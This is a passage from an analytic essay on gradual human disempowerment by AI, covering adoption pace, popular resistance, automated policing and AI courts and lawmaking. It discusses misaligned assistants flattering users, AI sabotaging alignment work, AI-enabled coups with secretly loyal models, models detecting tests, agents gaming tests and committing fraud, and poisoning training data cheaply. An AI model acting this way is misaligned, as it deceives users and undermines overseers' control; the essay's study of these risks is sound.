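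It is hard to see how the most powerful people would lose out. The presidents of the United States and China and the heads of the leading AI companies could all ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and they are few enough to strike a deal. According to the notes, gradual disempowerment with aligned AI would therefore mostly leave a small number of people with nearly all the power. One guess in the notes is that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

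This is a good argument against the claim that everyone would lose power, but the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe would still apply to people who own no shares. The argument also equates income with control. An owner whose AI system invests for him has effective control over the money only if he can tell when the system is serving him badly, and Christiano's investors cannot. Ownership also depends on the enforcement of property rights. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that it would be frightening to be a "useless head of state" in a machine economy that one does not understand. He granted that the machines or the governments relying on them might well go on respecting property rights, and called this one of the fuzzier parts of the story.

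*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also tries to make the best case for the other side, with a scenario in which everybody loses without anyone having to plot it. About twenty leading AI companies operate in several rival blocs. Their systems do not seek power but are somewhat misaligned. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. It becomes normal to let AI systems spend some resources on their own projects, and people adopt ideologies that justify this. Truthful assistants are still on sale, but few people want them. People who are uneasy start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks.

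The scenario's weak point is that it requires alignment to stay mediocre for years, while millions of AI systems could be working to improve it. Those systems might succeed, or they might be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, which would be the more familiar takeover scenario. But better alignment methods wouldn't help in this scenario, because customers don't want the AI systems those methods produce.

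The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, treats all this as a second phase that begins after developers have solved alignment. People would then need a stable arrangement that keeps them in effective control even though AI systems outcompete them at essentially everything. Mowshowitz also warns that "gradual" may mean only a few years. That would weaken one reason to worry less about a slow loss of power, which is that people can respond as problems appear.

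### Slow adoption and supervisory work

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that events will move that fast or in that direction. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. Researchers may invent methods quickly, but companies must then turn them into products, and people must change how they work before the economy changes much. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades.

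For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity hardly affected the productivity figures. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they redesigned whole buildings around the production line and retrained and reorganised their workers. AI faces a similar obstacle because much of what an organisation knows isn't written down. A system has to learn it on the job, sector by sector and sometimes firm by firm. This learning is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. A game-playing program can improve through millions of harmless games in a few hours, while self-driving cars took more than two decades of cautious trials.

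Narayanan and Kapoor also studied official decisions, collecting about fifty uses of software that predicts people's behaviour in order to decide how to treat them, such as by estimating the risk of crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods are hard to check, as hospitals discovered with a tool for predicting sepsis. It missed two-thirds of cases in use, though it had seemed accurate in testing, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

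Narayanan and Kapoor think people will still have work, but that more and more jobs will consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it. They compare this to the Industrial Revolution, before which most jobs were manual, whereas today many factory workers monitor and program machines. They do not think people need to approve every action, and concede that anyone who must do so will either start approving actions without checking them or lose out to a less careful competitor. Instead they recommend audits, monitors that alert people when something looks wrong, automatic shut-offs, and limits on what each system can access. They expect companies to adopt such measures largely out of self-interest, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable.

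The experience of self-driving car companies gives this some support. Waymo, which expanded cautiously, has the best safety record of the companies compared. Cruise moved faster, lost its licence and closed, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Klarna's retreat from automated customer service fits the same pattern.

Data on how people actually use AI are harder to interpret. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this was only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The same research estimated that labour productivity rose by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people produced about a quarter more in an hour with the tools than in an hour without them. These figures are two years old, from when few people used agents, but even then they were consistent with either fast or slow change. Starting from 3.5%, use would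 have to double just under four times to reach half of all working hours. That would take about four years if use doubled every year, and over eleven if it doubled every three years.

Working hours also become a poor measure of adoption as people delegate more, because an agent that works through the night unsupervised adds nothing to them. OpenAI and Anthropic already leave most of the execution of their research to agents, so adoption has not taken decades everywhere. But AI companies know these systems better than anyone and can often test code by running it. A tax office has neither advantage, so we can't safely infer from these companies' experience how quickly it will adopt AI. Governments may adopt AI faster for drafting than for automated decisions, since an official can ask a chatbot to summarise a consultation without running a trial first.

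Anthropic's experience also gives some support to both sides. Human code review became its bottleneck, as one would expect if people move from doing work to checking it. But companies under pressure try to remove bottlenecks. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this and call fully autonomous operation an "ever-present temptation", but they think the loss of control that comes with it will deter companies.

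Whether a race to the bottom is stopped depends on who suffers the harm and how soon anybody notices. A crash visibly damages the company that caused it. Regulators ended past races to the bottom in steamboats and meatpacking after deaths that were hard to hide. In the world Christiano describes, an automated company's figures look good because it has learned to make them look good, and the harm falls on other people years later. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that control is feasible because AI systems will not greatly outperform people who have AI help, including at persuasion. But in one trial, people usually chose whatever their own AI agent secretly favoured, which makes that argument harder to rely on.

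Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, saying that it needs separate analysis, so their argument does not cover the rivalry between states that matters most to Carl Shulman. They describe what they consider the median outcome and decline to predict what follows it, and they do not say that AI will stop improving. Someone could accept all of their history and still expect gradual disempowerment later in the century. New firms could also bring it forward, since a company that starts out with AI agents does not have to reorganise an existing business around them. Still, if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace, people will have decades to find out which kinds of supervision work, and that would considerably change the odds of disempowerment.

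### Whether people would resist

The philosopher Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. He objects that the people in them merely look on as disaster approaches, while real people form opinions about what is happening to them and some of them organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to poison training data, and American screenwriters struck in 2023, partly over the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may organise better than weavers did.

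Jedlička thinks two camps could form if governments do not share out the gains from AI or protect people's roles. "AI-loyalists" would depend on the AI industry for their living, while their opponents would have lost jobs or independence to it. He also doubts that all countries would go the same way. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's Communist Party tightly controls what companies may deploy. Even the expectation of very powerful AI could provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect its development before it arrives, which he calls a "social singularity". A widely believed prediction of disempowerment might therefore cause people to prevent it.

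Kulveit and colleagues are open to this criticism because they discuss revolt only briefly and assume that automated security forces would contain it. People in the older stories are less passive than Jedlička's account of the genre suggests. Christiano expected popular movements for reform, but thought that most would be badly directed and that states which slowed down sharply would fall behind economically and militarily. In the last version of Critch's story, people demand a shutdown. A critic of these stories has to show not only that people would resist, but that they would succeed.

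History is not encouraging on that point. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effect of their revolts was often short-lived. The screenwriters won limits on how studios use AI, but they did so by withholding work the studios still needed, and people would lose that kind of leverage, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Votes are a better hope because they do not depend on anyone's labour, and a majority that acted early enough could write its protections into law.

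Jedlička offers no forecast, and he allows that gradual disempowerment might go on for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupts it. A failed revolt could entrench the existing order for decades or even permanently. Conflict could also speed up a handover to AI, since a frightened government has more reason to automate its police and army. His argument therefore suggests that a smooth decline is less likely, but not that a good outcome is much more likely.

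His two camps may also change over time. He places the industry's employees and suppliers among the loyalists, but in a society that lives on payments funded by taxes on AI profits, nearly every household would have an interest in keeping the AI systems running. Organised resistance may have its best chance while people are losing their jobs, before those payments become most people's income.

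## Automated police

Most police forces have adopted machines for routine purposes, such as catching drivers who run red lights, but a government that fears a revolt has another reason to automate its police. Police work consists roughly of detecting a possible offence, settling on a suspect, deciding whether to act, and sometimes using force. A city can automate one of these tasks and leave the rest to people.

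### What machines already do

Automating detection mainly means that the police learn of far more offences. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) describes K5, a 300-pound security robot that could scan 1,500 number plates a minute for an estimated $6.25 an hour, a dollar less than the American minimum wage. Drones can do similar work from the air. Police in Chula Vista, California, have sent them to emergency calls since 2018, often ahead of officers, while a human pilot watches the video. Such devices also affect what officers do next, which critics can miss if they ask only whether a device is accurate. *The Unexpected Consequences of Automation in Policing* (Joh, 2022) gives the example of Chicago, where gunshot sensors changed how the police behaved.

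Police can use programs to suggest where to patrol or whom to investigate. In July 2025 officers arrested Angela Lipps at her home in Tennessee for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Face-recognition software had picked her out from billions of photographs its maker had collected from the internet. Vagle recounts in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* that Lipps had proof of being in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, but spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges. The software's maker said that police must corroborate a match independently. The West Fargo police admitted "a few errors" and changed their AI policies.

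People took every step after the match. Officers arrested her, prosecutors charged her, and two county jails held her. A human in the loop is someone who must approve an automated decision or can stop it. Having one did not help here, because nobody made the checks that would have cleared her. Vagle blames automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, and cites similar arrests in New York and Orlando. Such cases become known because they went wrong, so they don't show how often the software errs, but they do show that human approval can do little to catch its errors.

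AI programs also draft police reports for officers to correct and sign. Vagle cites a 2024 study that found this did not make officers any faster. The report is often the main record of why an officer suspected somebody and what the officer did, so a supervisor who later relies on it may be reading a program's guess at the officer's reasons.

Once a city automates the decision to penalise someone, a penalty can follow without anyone having considered the case. Red-light cameras come close to this. The camera photographs a car that enters the junction on a red light, and software can find the owner's address and print the ticket. But in Modesto, California, a police officer reviewed every case. He received about 40 each morning, spent a few hours on them and rejected about a fifth, for instance because a large vehicle blocked the view of the line.

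Police have kept much more human control over the use of force. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with a robot carrying explosives, but officers chose the plan and steered the robot. If a machine made that choice, a government could use violence without any officer agreeing to it. Going back to human police might also be difficult. *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police* (Joh, 2019) warns that officers may lose the skills and knowledge their job requires as machines take it over.

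### The officer who lets people off

Human officers ignore many of the offences they see. *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues, reports an experiment that showed how much this discretion matters even for a speed limit. The researchers gave 52 programmers the speeds a car's sensors recorded on an hour-long commute and the road's speed limits. Each programmer, working alone, wrote a program to issue tickets. According to the Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit.

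Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that computer science students at the US military academy at West Point wrote programs to issue speeding tickets. They had to settle questions that an officer with a speed gun never faces. A driver who stays above the limit for ten minutes may have committed one offence or, if the sensor takes a reading every second, 600. The car in the experiment went over the limit on hills even with cruise control set exactly to the limit, so a program without a margin would fine a driver who was trying to comply. Students told to apply the letter of the law found that their programs issued far more tickets than an officer would, since most officers tolerate an extra five to ten miles an hour.

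Hartzog and colleagues later estimated that one driver could get over 500 tickets in an hour. At most two police cars waited along that route on any given day. The experiment suggests that somebody has to decide how harsh automated enforcement will be, and that this person may be a programmer with no legal training. It is weaker evidence that real enforcement would be this harsh, because no sensible city would use a student's first attempt. The researchers thought that the police or the legislature could reduce the variation by writing a detailed specification and testing the software.

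Even an organisation with plenty of time and money may find this hard. Major League Baseball spent seven years automating the judgement of whether a pitch passes through the strike zone, an area over home plate that the rulebook defines by the batter's body. Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026) found in *Inside Baseball* that the league ended up enforcing a different zone from the one in its rulebook. The league also kept human umpires, and the machine decides when a team challenges a call. In a 2024 league survey, only 8% of players and coaches and 23% of fans wanted the machine to make every call.

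Hartzog and colleagues argue that the inefficiency of human policing protects liberty. Legislators wrote most laws on the assumption that enforcement would take considerable effort and that officers would sometimes be lenient. When detecting an offence took an officer's time, the police had to save that time for offences that mattered. Automated detection removes this restraint even if the law stays the same. An officer can also excuse a driver who is rushing someone to hospital, but a program can do so only if its designers anticipated the case. They add that societies sometimes improve because people break unjust laws, as Martin Luther King did, and that perfect enforcement could make this impossible.

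One proposal is that a city that automates one stage of enforcement should deliberately keep human work, and some unpredictability, at another. Modesto, for example, uses cameras but has an officer review what they record. Iowa City went further and banned tickets from automatic cameras unless an officer is there, sees the offence and issues the ticket in person.

But human review would be hard to sustain at the scale they fear. If the Modesto officer took three hours over his 40 cases, he spent four and a half minutes on each. At that rate, the 500 tickets from one commuter's hour would take him 37 and a half hours, nearly a full working week. The city would have to discard most of the tickets before he saw them, so it would have to write the leniency into the program.

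Police officers' discretion can also harm people. In *Man vs. Machine*, Quintanar (2017) compared speeding tickets that police wrote in Lafayette, Louisiana, with tickets from automatic cameras, which give an estimate of who actually speeds. Drivers ticketed by officers were significantly more likely to be black or female than drivers ticketed by cameras. Hartzog and colleagues concede the problem and quote Joh's observation that many traffic stops are pretexts to look for evidence of other crimes, though cameras would remove that pretext. In *The Lost Nuance of Big Data Policing*, Bambauer (2015) defends police use of consumer data partly because it can limit officers' discretion.

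Cameras also seem to change how people drive. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (2020) followed more than a million cars and found that after a ticket, the rate of speeding fell by a third and repeat offences by 70%. Larger fines had little further effect, so a city that detected offences reliably could set lower fines. For dangerous driving, a generous margin written into the law looks better than relying on the police to miss offences, which also protects reckless drivers. The argument for inefficient policing is much stronger for protest, because a government will not write a margin into the law for opponents it wants to silence.

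### The officer who refuses

Police and soldiers can also refuse an order. Rose Hadshar, who wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, said in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that staging a coup has required many people to cooperate, and that the possibility that they would refuse has limited what a ruler could attempt. If the army had AI systems loyal to him personally, a head of state could do without their cooperation and then cancel elections. Fisher (2025) adds in *Liberty by Design* that even people who obey may later tell the public what they did.

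Refusing to attack civilians seems to work when the ruler cannot find someone else to do it in time. In Gwangju in 1980, the provincial police chief refused to have his officers fire on protesters, and the army shot the protesters instead. In Moscow in August 1991, a special forces unit refused to storm the parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Fisher believes that most soldiers would never fire on civilians, even under a direct order, but history is less reassuring. If automated forces refuse, the ruler may only need to load a different model.

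Suppose a coup needs 1,000 officers, and each has a 1% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, about ten will refuse, and the chance that nobody does is about one in 23,000. If they are replaced by 1,000 copies of one AI model that also has a 1% chance of refusing, and the copies all respond to the order in the same way, the chance that none refuses is 99%. Real officers influence one another, so the difference would be smaller, but they still have different consciences and different relatives in the crowd.

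The calculation can also favour machines. If the model were 99% likely to refuse, the ruler would almost certainly have no force at all, and nobody can promise that of a human army. Automated police might also be less violent. An officer may shoot because he fears for his life, while a machine can wait because nobody minds losing it. It could also record everything it does and apply the same standard to everyone.

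These benefits depend on who controls the machines. A complete recording is useful only if someone outside the police can obtain it. Equal treatment requires software that hasn't picked up biases from its training data, and Joh mentions such bias as a known complaint about face recognition. A government that no longer risks its officers' lives may use force more often, so total violence may not fall even if each incident is less violent.

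Refusing unlawful orders is the hardest condition to meet. The ruler must not be able to retrain or replace the model on his own authority. Outsiders must be able to test the model without it recognising the test. Joe Carlsmith saw the same difficulty in testing models with mock opportunities to seize power. Somebody must decide what counts as unlawful when a president and a legislature each claim to be acting legally, as they probably would during a coup. The machine should be free to refuse an order to shoot but never an order to stop, because a machine that people cannot stop is also dangerous.

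Hadshar is cautious about technical fixes. She thinks auditing models for secret loyalties would help only in some scenarios, and might make one group's seizure of power less likely but another's more likely. She puts more hope in giving legislatures, courts and investigative journalists, and not just the executive, access to the best AI. She grants that nearly everyone would lose from an extreme concentration of power and so has a reason to prevent it, but argues that people may notice too late, or that those with influence may be getting too rich to object.

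### A city that fines every offence

In a hypothetical city, sensors detect every traffic offence, software checks every tax payment, and fines reach offenders' phones within seconds. When some roadworks end, a crew forgets to delete the temporary limit of 30 km/h from the city's database. The limit covers one kilometre of a road where it should be 50, and 20,000 drivers use that road each day. On the first morning the system fines thousands of them. Two weeks later hardly anyone goes above 30. Each trip takes 48 seconds longer than it should, so drivers together lose about 267 hours a day, while the city's figures show almost perfect compliance on that road.

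A human officer would probably have seen that the roadworks were over and left the drivers alone. Their speeding would also have been evidence against the limit. *Speed Limit* (2023) suggests that it may be rational to raise a limit when many otherwise law-abiding people break it and few of them crash. That evidence disappears once the penalties deter everyone from speeding.

Still, drivers can see that the road is clear, and thousands of angry people are hard to ignore. In Arlington, Texas, activists collected more than 11,000 signatures to force a vote on red-light cameras, and 59% of voters supported banning them. Strict enforcement can even expose a bad law sooner, because officers who quietly ignore it remove the pressure to repeal it.

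A wrong tax rule could last much longer. Suppose the software counts the repayment of a loan between relatives as income, and so fines 400 people a year €90 each. None of them sees the other cases. Contesting the fine would take a day, so most pay, and the city wrongly collects up to €36,000 a year. They could appeal to a judge, but only if they suspected the rule was wrong.

The city's programmers might not suspect it either. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes how the French tax authority turns about 3,500 pages of law into a bill for each taxpayer, using a program in a custom language from 1990. The program may contain mistakes, and researchers auditing it had to reverse-engineer the language. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) recommends formally verified software, which comes with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. But if the specification wrongly counts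 loan repayments as income, the program can meet it and still fine the wrong people. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) points out that an explanation of the code can similarly show how the program reaches a result without showing why the coder read the law that way.

Another AI system might find both mistakes. It could compare speed limits with the roadworks schedule every night and search the tax fines for odd patterns, more thoroughly than any clerk. This would work only if it did not share the first system's interpretation of the law. Baseball's challenge system has this weakness, since the machine can overrule an umpire but nobody can challenge the machine's ruling. Wang and colleagues noticed that fans praised the machine's calls as "correct" even though it was not enforcing the rulebook's strike zone.

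Mistakes would be even harder to find if the city prevented offences instead of punishing them. Schneier on Security's *AI and Microdirectives* describes a hypothetical government that sends people personal instructions all day on how to obey the law, using a system too complex for anyone to explain. If everyone complied, there would be no fines to count. In the city that does issue fines, officials could publish every rule in plain language with the number of people fined under it, and inspectors could interview a random sample of those people. This would at least give the 400 relatives a chance of finding out about each other.

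## Automated courts

If one of the 400 relatives fined over a repaid loan went to court, the judge would have several jobs. She would find the facts, such as whether the money was a repayment. She would interpret the law by deciding whether "income" includes repaid loans. If the taxpayer had missed a deadline because he was in hospital, she might have discretion to excuse him. She would give reasons, which he could challenge on appeal, and her ruling might develop the law by settling the question for the other 399.

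An AI system could do some of these jobs well and others badly. Software can match bank transfers to a loan agreement, but whether a hospital stay is a good enough excuse depends on the person and the circumstances. According to a review in Jotwell, the legal scholars Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman call this kind of individual judgement "equitable justice". They contrast it with "codified justice", in which a court applies a standard procedure to a set of facts. Codified justice is much easier to automate, and courts have started with it.

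### What courts have automated

Estonia never had a "robot judge". *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (World Economic Forum, 2019) repeated a Wired magazine story that the country's chief data officer was designing one for small claims. *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (Estonian Ministry of Justice, 2022) called the story misleading and said that nobody in the public sector had such a project or even the ambition. Estonia does have a semi-automated procedure for claims of up to €8,000. According to *Estonia* (AI Justice Atlas, 2026), a computer issues the orders from information the parties supply.

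Latvia has automated more. Since 1 July 2026, software there has handled undisputed debts of up to €15,000, according to bb.lv's *За вашими долгами идут роботы* (2026) ("Robots are coming for your debts"). The creditor enters the debtor's name and personal code, and the system looks up the address and sends a notice. If the debtor objects within 30 days, the creditor has to bring an ordinary lawsuit. If the debtor does not reply, the system generates an order within seven days, with an electronic seal in place of a judge's signature. The news site credits "neural networks", but ordinary software can do the form checks and default orders it describes.

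The Latvian system does almost none of a judge's work, because it never examines whether the debt exists and treats the debtor's silence as agreement. That is usually reasonable, but a debtor who has moved without updating the register may lose a case without hearing about it. Latvian courts received more than 205,000 of these applications last year, so if 1% led to a mistaken order, about 2,000 people would be ordered to pay money they don't owe.

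Judges elsewhere mostly use AI as an assistant. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) describes a December 2025 survey of 502 US federal judges, of whom 112 replied. Most of those who replied use AI in some way, but fewer than one in four use it daily or weekly, according to ABA Journal's *AI use by federal judges is broad but infrequent, new study shows*. These figures are rough because 78% of the judges did not reply. One appeal judge disclosed asking a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* points out that a judge may have no duty to disclose such help, so others may say nothing. PYMNTS reports that two judges admitted their staff had used AI to help draft orders that contained errors.

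China has promoted "smart courts" for about a decade. Their software finds similar past cases and can warn a judge whose draft ruling departs from them. The Supreme People's Court said in December 2022 guidance that AI must not decide cases in place of judges. Even so, these warnings may push judges to follow past rulings.

AI may first take over deciding cases in private arbitration, where the parties agree to let someone other than a court settle their dispute. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, claim that their product, Arbitrus, performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to $10,000. They are selling it, so their claim needs independent testing. The American Arbitration Association has also developed an AI platform. Arbitration is usually confidential and sets no precedent, so even an excellent AI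 arbitrator would do little to develop the law.

### Experiments with AI judges

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Comparing the versions shows which of these factors affects the outcome.

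Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges but not GPT-4o, which followed precedent, as law students had done in the same experiment. According to Tech.co's *Study*, the model followed precedent over 90% of the time and the students 85%. Posner and Saran tried and failed to prompt the model into behaving more like the judges. The evidence on the judges is thin, because only 31 took part and they were split across four versions of a single case, about eight to each. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

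A 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, used a dispute in which the court had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied. Some versions used a rule, which fixes the answer in advance, like a speed limit. Others used a standard, which leaves more to the court, like a duty to drive safely. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, Posner and Saran report that the judges followed the law more often under the rule, though the difference was not statistically significant. They also report that the judges made errors under both, while the model made none.

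Posner calls the model a formalist. A formalist judge applies the legal rules to the facts and ignores anything the rules treat as irrelevant, such as whether the defendant is likeable. Legal realists reply that judges also respond to fairness and social pressure, even if their written opinions cite only rules. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that AI learns the "official story" from those opinions and has no access to the influences they leave out. He also asked whether anybody would want law students as judges, since they follow precedent too.

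Agreement with precedent is a poor test of judgement because a precedent can be wrong. If the first court to hear a loan-repayment case misread the tax code, a judge who always followed precedent would repeat the mistake 399 times. A judge who bends the rule for a sympathetic taxpayer treats similar people differently, which is unfair, but she may also be the first to notice that the rule is too harsh. The experiments can't show which she is doing. *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, from the University of Chicago Law School, excerpts a Washington Post column suggesting that the judges' fallibility and their wisdom might be the same thing.

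A more basic objection in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2024) is that even if an AI system could accurately predict what a good judge would decide, its prediction would come from correlations between things like patterns of syntax in legal texts. The law professor Eugene Volokh would judge AI by its results. He argues that if software regularly wrote more persuasive opinions than human judges, people should in principle accept it as a judge. Volokh's test is easier to apply, but a persuasive opinion can still be wrong. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection matters most for cases unlike any in the past, where old correlations may stop holding and nobody has a correct answer to check the AI's decision against.

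Precedent often fails to settle the hardest appeals. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals that had divided human judges in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four AI models of differing ability wrote 1,200 arguments as advocates. For each trial, Suttle and Lillis drew one argument for each side at random, always from different models, and gave the pair to 20 AI judges. Every advocate was equally likely to argue either side, so if the quality of advocacy made no difference, each would win about half the time.

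The stronger advocate typically won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. Large commercial models varied less than some others, from about 66% to 79%. Giving the advocates a summary of what the real lawyers had argued changed most of these figures only slightly, which suggests that the weaker advocates lost partly because of how they presented their arguments.

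Some persuadability is healthy, since a judge who never changes her mind in response to a good argument isn't really hearing the parties. But a litigant who can pay for a better AI advocate would win more often with the same case. All 20 judges were AI models, so the experiment doesn't show whether human judges would be harder to persuade. Low persuadability isn't necessarily good. The least persuadable judge was a small model set to minimal reasoning, and Suttle and Lillis found evidence that some models are hard to persuade only because they cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one.

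AI models had trouble giving reasons when they took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that human examiners would have disqualified the written ruling outright. One remarked that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". When another model graded the answers, its marks differed substantially from the examiners'. Newer models probably write better rulings. Even then, as Posner notes, the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. Human judges' reasons can be misleading in the same way, but their colleagues often know them well enough to guess the real ones.

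### AI as subject, user and maker of law

In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University, considers legal roles for AI beyond that of judge. He argues that AI agents will be subject to the law, use it and make it, and that each of these roles makes the others harder to regulate.

Agents are already subjects of law in practice, if not formally. Kolt describes a founder who tells several agents to research a market and build a prototype, then leaves them alone. One may breach a website's terms of use while collecting data, and another may write a fraudulent sales forecast. The law deters people from such acts partly by threatening to punish them. A court could have an agent deleted or confiscate its assets, but nobody knows whether the threat would deter it, and developers may not want to build in such penalties. Kolt would prefer agents that treat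 the law as binding even when nobody is checking, an attitude the philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the "internal point of view". He admits that this would be hard to achieve, because tests measure behaviour and agents tend to find shortcuts to pass them.

The same agents may need to use the law, for instance to buy data under a contract and sue the supplier if it doesn't deliver. They cannot yet sue in their own names, so Kolt suggests that they might hire people to do it. In November 2026 Estonia's government approved an identifying code for AI agents, according to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026). The code is meant to link each agent to a person and to distinguish what that person does from what the agent does for them. It would help a court find somebody to hold responsible, though that person may not know what their agent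 did.

AI also drafts legislation. A Brazilian city used it for this in 2023, and the United Arab Emirates has indicated that it plans to do so nationally. Only a few companies build the best models, so versions of the same model may both draft a statute and interpret it. Kolt fears a "legal monoculture" in which one model's quirks spread through all of the law. An agent could also write rules that suit itself, such as lenient ones for cryptocurrency trading. Kolt's real example is the "Constitution" that Anthropic uses to guide Claude. Its listed authors include several Claude models as well as five employees. This is a company document, and Anthropic invited the models to contribute, so it shows that AI can help write its own rules but not that people have lost control of those rules.

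Kolt thinks law made by AI could stop being law in any useful sense. Rules might change faster than people can learn them, or demand precautions that no human could take. Courts might explain their rulings in reasoning that people cannot follow. Using law to control AI would then be circular, because AI would be writing the law. Kolt also gives the main counterargument, that corporations and governments are far more powerful than any individual, yet the law has restrained them with mixed success. But corporations have also shaped the laws that govern them, so the analogy supports both hope and worry. Kolt doesn't estimate how likely any of this is.

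### A closed loop

Suppose a legislature asks an AI system to rewrite the tax code. To catch people who disguise wages as family gifts, the system drafts a rule that counts regular payments between relatives as income, but the rule doesn't exempt loan repayments. A second system scans bank accounts and finds that Marta receives €200 a month from her brother, who is repaying a €4,800 loan. It fines her €90. She contests the fine, and one AI advocate argues for her and another for the tax office. An AI judge rules that the words of the statute plainly cover her case, and an AI appeal court agrees. All six systems run on the same model. Parts of such a court already exist in research, for example in *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026).

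Some errors can still be corrected. Marta's advocate is instructed to win, so it will probably raise the missing exemption, even though the same model left it out when drafting the statute. However, a judge model that reads the statute the way it wrote it may favour the tax office's argument. Giving both sides equally good advocates would remove the advantage that Suttle and Lillis measured, but if both advocates are copies of one model, neither will raise an argument that the model misses.

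An appeal is useful mainly when the second court makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose AI courts decide 100,000 cases a year and get 10% wrong, and everyone who wrongly loses appeals. If the appeal court corrects nine in ten of these mistakes, whatever their cause, it corrects 9,000 of the 10,000. But if eight in ten of the mistakes come from a misreading that both courts share, it corrects only 1,800, and 8,200 people remain wrongly treated.

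Even then, an appeal would catch some mistakes. Feiner reports in *All rise for JudgeGPT* that Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, used to review complaints that lower judges had ignored key evidence or failed to rule on part of a case. A second run of the same model could catch many such omissions. It would be much less likely to catch Marta's problem, because nobody in her case overlooked anything the model treats as important.

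The appeal court could use another company's model, but this may help less than expected. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that people disagree about legal questions much more than models do, even when the models come from different families. It also cites data from the legal scholar Jonathan Choi showing that three leading models were each about 20 to 24 percentage points from the average human answer. A typical person was 21 to 23 points away, so a single model was about as unusual as a single person. But if nine people differ from the average independently, their combined answer will be only about seven points off, while the combined answer of nine models that lean the same way will be roughly as far off as one model's. The average human answer may be wrong, and the models may agree because they are right, but their agreement isn't much evidence that they are.

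Disagreement between judges is also useful. Suttle and Lillis could identify hard cases because human judges had dissented, and a court whose judges are all copies of one another would seldom produce a dissent. *Generative Gap Filling* points out that a model's uncertainty can be measured, so a court could send the doubtful cases to people. But Choi's two measures of confidence gave sharply different results, and a model may be confidently wrong about Marta.

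If courts shared a model, a dishonest litigant would also have more to gain from tampering with it. A speaker in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* cited Google research on how someone could plant a false fact in a model's training data by spending as little as $60 on expired web domains. If every court used that model, no appeal would correct the false fact.

Published reasons could expose some of these mistakes, and people could read them all, at least at first. If Latvia published a page of reasons for each of last year's 205,000 debt applications, ten full-time readers could get through them in a year at five minutes each. If cheap justice multiplied the number of cases by a hundred, the country would need a thousand readers. They could check a random sample instead. A sample of 1,000 rulings would almost certainly include a mistake that affects one case in a hundred,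 but would miss a mistake that affects one in 10,000 about nine times out of ten. The readers must also recognise the mistake, which is hard when a ruling follows the words of the statute, as Marta's does.

### Justice for people whom courts now fail

Without an AI judge, many people, including most of the 400 relatives, would have no judge at all, because going to court costs more than it is worth. A free AI court that answered in ten minutes could be wrong fairly often and still serve them better than no court. It would also decide cases with the same facts the same way, which tired and overworked human judges may not do.

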